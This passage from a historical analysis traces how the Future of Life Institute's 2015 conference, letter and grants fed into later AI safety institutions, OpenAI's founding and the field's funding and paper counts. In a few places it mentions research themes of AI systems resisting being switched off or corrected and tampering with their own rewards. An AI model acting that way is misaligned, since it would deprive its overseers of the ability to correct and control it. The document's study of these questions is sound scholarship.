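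Bengio and Hinton both attributed the change in their forecasts to the performance of AI systems. Neither credited a conference or a letter in these statements. Bengio had heard the arguments directly six years earlier without reacting this way. FLI may still have helped by making the arguments familiar, so that he could see at once why a shorter timeline was alarming. This is a plausible inference, not something he said in these statements, and Hinton reached a similar position without attending the Puerto Rico conference.

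The public statements by Hinton and Bengio had no visible effect on the average researcher's estimate of the danger. Grace and colleagues ran their 2023 survey about five months after Hinton left Google, and respondents rated extremely bad outcomes no more likely than in 2022.

### Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni

LeCun also signed the 2015 letter and spoke at Asilomar, but he did not change his mind. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that most people who worried about a superintelligent AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". In June 2023 he called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

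LeCun gave his main reason in a 2019 article for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no need to build it into machines. Russell objects that a machine needs no such drive, since almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun knew this argument and thought engineers could handle the problem. He supported FLI's research agenda and attended its conference, but rejected the concern that had led its founders to create the institute.

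Etzioni was sceptical for a similar reason. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he wrote that the dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". His point was that a system could be very intelligent without acting on goals of its own. By November 2016 he had apologised for his tone towards Bostrom but had not conceded the argument.

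### Did anyone credit Puerto Rico or Asilomar?

No mainstream AI researcher is known to have written that either conference changed their mind about AI risk. The strongest praise for the conferences came from Nate Soares of MIRI and from Tegmark, who were both already convinced of the risk.

Bart Selman described progress in AI as "both exciting and somewhat concerning" in a comment on Müller and Bostrom's survey, giving self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as examples. The comment, which appears in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, is undated, but he probably wrote it when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, before FLI existed. He went from co-chairing the sceptical AAAI panel to advising MIRI in 2015, but he may not have changed his mind after FLI was founded.

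Paul Christiano, who attended the Puerto Rico conference and won a 2015 grant, has become more worried since. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But he was working on alignment before FLI funded him, so he is not an example of a researcher the conference won over.

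This lack of testimony is only weak evidence against the claim that the conferences converted many researchers. People seldom remember where they first took an argument seriously, and scientists may prefer to say that evidence persuaded them rather than a conference in Puerto Rico. The conferences may also have had an effect that nobody would call a conversion, by making researchers who were already concerned about safety, such as the postdoc who hid his interest from his professor, more willing to talk about it.

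## New institutions and research programmes after 2015, and what can be traced to these events

New institutions are easier to document than changes of mind, because people have to raise money, recruit staff and write things down. In its annual report for 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that many other groups had taken up the cause of beneficial AI as a result of its conference, letters and grants. Its first example was a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's conference in spring 2015. Organisers usually start planning such workshops months ahead, so they had probably begun before FLI's Puerto Rico conference. Most of FLI's other examples were talks and events that involved its own members or advisers.

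The table shows how strong the evidence is for a link between FLI's events and each of nine later developments. A link counts as documented, however small it is, if a participant or funder described it or it appears in an acknowledgement. It is plausible if the same people and ideas were involved but the link is inferred, and unsupported if the only evidence is timing and a similar subject.

| Development | Best evidence for a link | Grade |
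|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI programme, 2015 | Its staff attended the conference and used the letter as evidence | Documented, though its interest came first |
| Workshop on reliable machine learning, 2016 | The 2015 grants supported it | Documented |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | An FLI grant supported one of its authors | Documented |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, 2016 | FLI helped to fund its research | Documented for the research, plausible for the founding |
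| National Science Foundation call | The letter was part of the reason an official contacted Russell | Documented, at second hand |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Musk and Sutskever attended the conference | Plausible |
| DeepMind's safety team | DeepMind's founders helped to organise the conference | Plausible |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Its first two chairs had been on the conference committee | Plausible |
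| DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2016 | Similar subject | Unsupported |

### Open Philanthropy's AI programme

Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed AI risk informally for several years before FLI's first conference. They thought it was worth investigating because the stakes were high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. The conference and the letter therefore affected a decision that was already under way.

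GiveWell did not know whether the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, but it saw a reason to prepare either way. If they had, GiveWell reasoned, their support was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without engaging with the question, the people best placed to examine the risk might be neglecting it. This argument overlooks signatories like Dietterich and Horvitz, who had considered loss of control and judged it a low priority.

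FLI also gave Open Philanthropy experience and staff, including Daniel Dewey. Without FLI, Open Philanthropy would probably still have funded AI safety, but perhaps later and with fewer contacts among AI researchers. It soon became a much larger funder of AI safety than FLI. Its first big grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley, about $5.5 million, was roughly four-fifths of the total for FLI's 37 awards in 2015.

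### The Berkeley centre and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. Berkeley's announcement named Open Philanthropy as the main funder and mentioned research grants from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. FLI's 2015 grant to Russell was about a sixteenth of Open Philanthropy's contribution. The early papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning credit FLI, so its support for the research is well documented.

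Russell had been warning about AI publicly since the spring of 2014, so Open Philanthropy could have found him without FLI's help. FLI may still have made the centre easier to set up. Russell and Open Philanthropy's Howie Lempel both attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy had seen Russell's plans through the grant competition before it considered funding a whole centre.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote it for machine learning researchers and described five problems that people could study with ordinary experiments. One is how to stop a system from causing harm as a side effect of its task. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer. Another is how to supervise a system when checking everything it does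 is impractical, which is close to Christiano's proposal to FLI. His 2015 grant supported him, according to the acknowledgements.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. Two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and won FLI grants. A third, Amodei, had served on the review panel. Open Philanthropy thought this might have increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety but was not confident, with good reason. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on superhuman AI in early 2015 and singled out Amodei for thanks in the second. Amodei was therefore already discussing the subject in detail by the time FLI received its first proposals. The grants and the panel probably contributed to the paper, but several of the six were committed to the subject before either existed.

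Steinhardt's workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer has the simplest connection with FLI, because the grant programme supported it directly. The workshop is also one of the smallest developments in the table.

### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

Open Philanthropy reports that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 letter. The NSF, as a government agency, could direct far more money to a subject than FLI could. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's call for proposals in an NSF Robust Intelligence programme call on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Percy Liang was using his FLI grant to work on much the same problem.

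This is the best evidence that FLI's letter influenced an institution outside its own circle. But the account is second-hand, and Open Philanthropy described it as its "understanding". Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition had also contributed, and did not report how much of Russell's language the NSF used or whether the call increased spending. It concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on government calls than it had thought.

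The evidence of a link to DARPA is much weaker. In 2016 the agency started a programme on explainable AI, to help users understand why a machine learning system reached a decision. Open Philanthropy suggested that the programme might be connected to the interest and press coverage FLI's competition had attracted, but it had no specific information to support this. The subjects overlap, since FLI had funded Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich to work on explanations. But in 2009 the AAAI panel had already discussed making machines' reasoning clearer, and the military had its own need for explanations, because an intelligence analyst who receives a warning from a neural network has to decide whether to trust it.

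### DeepMind's safety team and the Partnership on AI

DeepMind's three founders were on the Puerto Rico conference's organising committee, but they were interested in safety before FLI existed. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board, and Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence years earlier. DeepMind's clearest connections with FLI are through its staff and research. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, later became a safety researcher at DeepMind. Laurent Orseau, who attended the conference, co-wrote the paper on interrupting learning systems that FLI credits to Bostrom's centre.

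Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practice for AI and discuss its effects on society. Its first chairs were Eric Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, both members of FLI's conference committee. The conference may have helped rival companies get used to discussing such questions together. But Horvitz had been organising experts to study AI's effects since 2008, and might well have helped to start the partnership even without FLI.

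### How far the evidence on OpenAI reaches

OpenAI is by far the best documented development in the table, because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, as a non-profit laboratory that they would co-chair.

The evidence for a connection between the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI starts with the conference's group photograph. The Future of Life Institute's caption names Musk, his aide Sam Teller, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's founders. Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research, and Musk considered him essential. On the day OpenAI was announced, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". He also sent his congratulations that day to eight members of the founding team, of whom only Sutskever is in the photograph. Altman and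 Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, are not in it. Musk, OpenAI's main early donor, and Sutskever, its leading scientist, were therefore in the same hotel for a weekend. What they discussed there is unknown, and FLI's confidentiality rule would have discouraged other guests from reporting it.

Altman's interest in AI risk seems to have come from outside FLI. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject and did not mention FLI. In the second post he complained that there had been little discussion of what to do about the threat, though FLI had published its letter and a long list of research priorities less than two months before. He either had not noticed them or did not think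 they answered the question. He may have absorbed some of FLI's ideas indirectly, since he thanked Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, who had attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference, for reading drafts.

According to Musk's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), Altman asked him in early March 2015 for help with an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. This was separate from FLI's letter, which contained no call for legislation. On May 25, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

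A month later, on June 24, Altman sent a fuller plan for a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. Musk replied, "Agree on all". A week later, while Musk was still planning the laboratory with Altman, FLI announced the safety research grants Musk had funded.

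According to Lopatto's (2026) notes on the trial, Brockman said that when he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking of doing something in AI, and Altman said he was too. They later had dinner in Menlo Park to discuss general AI, and Musk arrived an hour late. FLI was not involved in the conversation or the dinner.

Musk's explanation of his motives also centres on Google. According to the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, he learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, tried to prevent the sale, and then held several dinners about countering Google and promoting AI safety. FLI did not exist when this began. At the trial he gave a more personal cause, a 2015 argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, according to Fortune (2026). The word means someone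 who favours humans over digital life. He also testified that he had wanted "a counterpoint against Google" after talks with Page and President Obama failed to produce action, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*.

These accounts need some caution. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust, so he had good reason to emphasise his fears for humanity and Altman's promises. OpenAI's lawyer replied that safety had not been a priority for Musk, who had called employees working on it "jackasses". The court did not settle the argument, because in May 2026 the advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Neither side had much reason to mention the Puerto Rico conference, so their silence is only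 weak evidence that it didn't matter.

The evidence thus shows only who attended the conference. Musk's fear of Google could by itself explain why he supported both FLI and OpenAI. The conference might have strengthened that fear or introduced him to Sutskever. An email from early 2015 mentioning either would raise the grade for this link from plausible to documented.

### Other explanations

Each of the main rival explanations predicts something different, so the records can help to separate them.

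| Cause | What it predicts | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's events, 2015 | New work by guests and grant recipients, using FLI's money or wording | The NSF call, *Concrete Problems*, the Berkeley centre's research |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Interest among people with no contact with FLI, who name the book | Altman's blog post |
| Progress in deep learning, from about 2012 | New laboratories and competition for researchers, whether or not the founders fear AI | OpenAI's recruitment, DARPA's programme |
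| AlphaGo, 2016 | A burst of activity after March 2016 | Possibly the Partnership on AI |
| Other donors | New centres wherever those donors choose to spend | The Berkeley centre's size |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rapid growth from 2023 onwards | None of the nine developments |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. That was too late to explain the founding of OpenAI or Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority. The Berkeley centre and the Partnership on AI followed within about six months of the match, but both took time to arrange, so their founders may have started before it. ChatGPT came far too late to explain any of these developments, but it helps explain the later growth of AI safety, which can't be attributed to FLI merely because FLI came first.

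Some of these causes influenced one another. Bostrom's book helped create the audience for FLI's conference, where he spoke, and progress in deep learning made AI researchers more willing to attend. Open Philanthropy was both a rival donor and a partner in FLI's grant competition. The credit can't be divided into percentages, because removing one cause would have changed the effect of the others. Without Bostrom's book, for example, FLI's conference might have been smaller and drawn less interest from donors.

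Progress in deep learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since it could have led to much of the same activity without these events. Once companies started to put learning systems into cars and hospitals, somebody would have studied how those systems fail. But progress in deep learning doesn't explain the form of the research as well. A company worried about faulty products has little reason to ask whether a robot would let people switch it off, and the groups that studied this question had close ties to FLI, FHI and MIRI.

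### Did FLI help to start a race?

If FLI's events contributed to OpenAI, they may also have contributed to the competition between AI companies. People who believe that superintelligence will be extremely powerful have a reason to be careful with it, but also a reason to build it before someone they distrust does. In his email of May 2015, Altman went from the danger of AI to the race to build it within a few sentences. In June he suggested delaying the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

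OpenAI and DeepMind competed intensely for researchers from the start. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team "to try to kill it". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or be "whipped". Musk said he gave OpenAI about $38 million in all, nearly four times his pledge to FLI.

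Some people concerned about AI risk immediately objected to OpenAI's plan to distribute AI as widely as possible. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, criticised the plan with a parable in which elites send every household instructions for building an atomic bomb so that no one country can monopolise atomic weapons. Both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

A correspondent sent the post to Musk in January 2016, and Sutskever summarised its argument for his colleagues. If a safe AI takes three years to build and an unsafe one takes two, publishing OpenAI's research could let someone careless with enough computers finish a year before the careful team. If the first system then improves very quickly, the careful team never catches up. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share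 the science". Musk answered, "Yup". Their exchange addressed the danger of publishing but not that of adding another competitor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also attended the Puerto Rico conference, has gone further, arguing that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He is criticising what Musk did after the conference, and if he is right about the cooperation, the conference had probably encouraged it.

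FLI's defenders can reply that the race had already begun. Google bought DeepMind a year before the conference, and large companies were competing for deep learning researchers with very high pay. Google was paying $165,000 a year in salary and about $600,000 in stock to one scientist whom OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk's quarrel with Google was older than FLI, and FLI's letter asked for research rather than a new laboratory. Safety researchers at the rival companies also worked together, as OpenAI and DeepMind did on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences.

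The reply is convincing about the race's origin, but less so about its intensity. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, another leading competitor. People worried about AI therefore supplied money and talent to companies trying to build it. Russell was paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness for Musk at the 2026 trial. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports his warning that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

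Most of this criticism applies to the wider movement, and above all to Musk and Altman, rather than to FLI's events. But if the conference deserves some credit for OpenAI's safety research because it introduced Musk to Sutskever, it also deserves some blame for the race. The evidence for both claims is equally weak.

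## Counts of AI safety papers, researchers and funding

Nobody has consistently measured the size of the AI safety field from before 2015 to the present. Separate counts of funding, people and papers cover parts of the period, and each depends heavily on how its compiler defined "AI safety".

### Money

The best early figures come from Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. He counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and included the projects FLI had funded. He left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, because its relevance and budgets were hard to establish. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which runs to 2023, defines the field similarly, including research on the risks of advanced AI but not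 work on fairness, privacy or effects on jobs.

| Year | Spending or grants | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost entirely FHI and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same two, plus the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | More than 50 organisations |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Farquhar's forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | The effective altruism movement's spending, as estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
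| 2022 | About $117 million | Grants from four large funders |

The 2022 figure is the sum of McAleese's estimates for Open Philanthropy ($73 million), the FTX Future Fund ($32 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($7 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($5 million). Some of the FTX money may never have reached its recipients, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders. McAleese thought AI companies contributed roughly another $32 million a year.

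Farquhar assumed that recipients of the 2015 grants spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their money in 2016, since universities take months to pass grants on. His figures for individual projects add up to about $2.3 million of FLI-funded spending in 2016, plus $130,000 at Bostrom's centre in 2015. The grants therefore made up 35 per cent of the field's spending in 2016, about a quarter of the two-year total of $9.84 million, and about two-thirds of the increase between the two years. Counting all $6.7 million at the time of the award would raise the two-year share to nearly half, but this would compare what FLI promised with what everyone else spent.

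Even the lower share slightly overstates FLI's contribution. Farquhar counted Stefano Ermon's work on probabilistic inference because FLI had paid for it, but he would have left out the same work if a government agency had paid for it. Without FLI's grants, and assuming no other donor had replaced the money, spending by his count would still have risen from $1.75 million to about $4.3 million in two years.

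The grants were small by later standards. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to alignment research, about 50 times the total for FLI's 37 awards. Spending across the field in 2025 can be roughly estimated from McAleese's figure of 1,100 people working in it. At $150,000 to $300,000 each, they would cost $165 million to $330 million a year. The 2015 grants, spread over three years, came to about $2.2 million a year, or around 1 per cent of that.

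### People

Counts of researchers are even rougher. Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. McAleese listed organisations, estimated their staff from websites and publications, and arrived at totals of about 400 full-time people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The 2025 total is made up of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy.

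His method works badly for earlier years because it assumes that each organisation had its current staff from the day it opened. It counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, for example. His model gave about 50 people for 2015, but a researcher who was in the field at the time thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. If 30 is right, the field grew by about 45 per cent a year until 2022 and 40 per cent a year after that, so the rate changed little. But McAleese had found more organisations by 2025, which exaggerates the recent growth.

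By the founding dates on his list, 48 of roughly 70 technical groups started between 2021 and 2024, and only six between 2015 and 2017. Three of those six are Russell's centre and the groups led by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, and all three researchers had support from the 2015 grants. A fourth is OpenAI. Some of the dates look too early. The list gives 2016 for Truthful AI, for example, which Evans founded later. Groups that closed are also less likely to appear on the list.

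Several readers thought the 2025 count was too low. A member of Russell's centre put its technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's figure of 10, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without calling it that.

### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has the broadest count of papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the field as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. ETO sorts the articles with a machine learning model trained on staff judgements.

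ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives a total of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output rising by 315 per cent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. ETO's *AI safety* has the latest data, for 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations, or 21 per cent, which implies a total of about 56,000.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much narrower count, covering three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. The "AI safety" category included only work on the most capable systems and on misalignment, while fairness, reliability, truthfulness and most explainability research went into other categories.

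| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The early numbers may be too low, because the classifier screened for "frontier" AI, a term hardly anyone used in 2019. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

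### How the definition changes the result

The 2015 grants' share of the field depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. By Farquhar's definition, they provided 35 per cent of the field's funding in 2016. By ETO's definition, they account for a much smaller share of the research. If the number of articles grew steadily from 2017 to 2022, ETO's total implies about 2,200 articles in 2017. The 43 papers FLI reported equal about 2 per cent of that year's output, although the grant recipients took more than a year to produce them. The first percentage is of funding and the second is of papers, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

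The definition also affects whether safety research appears to be gaining on the rest of AI. In ETO's first two counts, safety stayed at about 2 per cent of AI research because the whole field was growing quickly too. At the three conferences, safety's share rose fivefold between 2019 and 2023 and more than fivefold again by 2026.

Funding estimates depend just as much on whose work is counted. McAleese's estimates of what universities contributed each year, beyond grants from the main funders, ranged from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure covers only academics with ties to effective altruism, and the high one includes others whose work might be relevant. He settled on about $1 million, plus $10 million in 2023 from a National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund.

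In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of AI safety, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include research on discriminatory hiring software. They find the definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. ETO's rules normally exclude research agendas, so, oddly, FLI's 2015 research priorities document would probably not count as AI safety research.

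### When the growth came

Funding sped up first, growing by nearly 90 per cent a year between 2014 and 2019 and by about 43 per cent a year between 2019 and 2022, although the estimates do not cover quite the same donors. FLI's grants clearly contributed to the first part of that rise. But the money was temporary, and Farquhar warned of a "funding cliff" when the projects ended in 2018. He hoped that researchers trained on them would move to the new centres. Some of the early growth also came from researchers leaving nonprofits for DeepMind or OpenAI, where they cost far more without necessarily producing more.

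Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for work on technical safety, ethics and policy published between 1985 and 2019. They also found a marked increase in papers from 2015. The timing of the increase fits FLI's events better than its subjects do. Interpretability and explainability contributed most of the growth, and Juric and colleagues attributed the rise of the fast-growing subjects mainly to near-term applications in areas such as medicine and transport. Value alignment was growing quickly from a small base. Interruptibility and reward hacking, which are closer to the worries of MIRI and FHI, remained minor topics.

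Differences between countries also make it harder to credit FLI with the broad growth. In ETO's latest data, output from American organisations rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output rose by 365 per cent and Indian output by 1,481 per cent. FLI's early conferences and grants had reached few researchers in China or India.

In the narrow count, the big jump came in 2024, nine years after the grants and two years after ChatGPT, when the number of papers rose from 101 to 370. Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations wrote most of the new papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers they could check in 2026. Across all years, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy and eight credit FLI. This count starts too late to include most work from the 2015 grants, and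 later papers by a student whom an early grant drew into the field would not credit FLI. Still, if FLI's money had been a direct cause of the later boom, its name would probably appear more often.

### Universities and companies

FLI's money had its largest measurable effect in universities. By Farquhar's project figures, universities accounted for about 43 per cent of the field's spending in 2016 and companies for 24 per cent. FLI's 2015 grants paid for roughly 70 per cent of the university share. AI Impacts also notes that academic technical research was very diverse and mostly funded through FLI.

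The balance has since moved towards nonprofits. In McAleese's figures for 2025, about 43 per cent of technical staff work in nonprofits, 27 per cent in companies, 22 per cent in universities and 8 per cent in government. These are shares of people rather than money, and he may have missed many academics, so the universities' share may have fallen less than it appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

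University researchers still write most of the papers. Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles in ETO's data are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. Company papers are cited more on average, however. Microsoft's articles average about 100 citations, compared with 57 for Tsinghua University, which has the second most articles. DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51.

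### Two pictures of the field

Two studies of who works on AI safety reached very different conclusions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, based on effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of existential risk. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their example, a computer science student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student later realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments.

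*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this study to warn of intellectual monoculture. A small, close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation may fail to notice its own mistakes, and this group has considerable influence on policy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a much more varied field. They searched two databases in November 2023, traced further papers from 11 influential ones, and read 383 papers in full. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrong labels that confuse a classifier. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own rewards or resisting correction. This category also included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation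 of ordinary engineering safety, and that presenting it as a field about extinction could drive away people who do useful work.

Each study's findings largely reflect how it chose its sample. Ahmed and colleagues looked where the existential-risk community gathers, so they were unlikely to find engineers who verify aircraft software. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included "robust" among their search terms and left out the forums, so they were bound to find many papers on noisy data. Work from FLI's circle still appears among the 11 influential papers in their broader study, including FLI's research priorities document, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first paper from Russell's group on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

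### Did early funders narrow the field?

Critics say that money from a few like-minded donors made AI safety too narrow. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism encouraged uniform thinking and shut out other voices. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also links the movement's ideas to eugenics, points to "overlapping funding networks" and to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These frameworks affect which tests people build, and the tests affect which research can get funded and published. For example, if funders pay for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, a student can easily write a paper using them, while a student studying how the same model treats black job applicants may have to build a test first.

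The 2015 grants are a poor example of this narrowing. GiveWell called FLI's agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". The call for proposals covered legal, ethical and economic topics from the research priorities document, and included the question of how a society with little employment could flourish. Most of the technical money went to university computer scientists, but critics can fairly point out that a third of the total went to organisations concerned with existential risk or effective altruism.

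The criticism fits later funding better. FLI limited its own 2018 round to artificial general intelligence. Open Philanthropy later recommended $15.7 million, more than twice the total of the 2015 awards, for projects on deep learning that could help with alignment. Nearly all the recipients were at universities, including Michael Wellman, who had held a 2015 grant, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. But the programme did not cover research on unemployment or legal liability. This may have been sensible for a funder that considered alignment more neglected, and alignment researchers had plenty of use for the money.

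The field has since broadened again. *Studying People to Study AI* says that the field responded to its critics by taking in more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, and the conference count shows how many papers now come from outside the original network. But safety and ethics research remain divided. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community. FLI's 2015 call had partly crossed that divide by including privacy, jobs and law, but it did not list discrimination as a topic.
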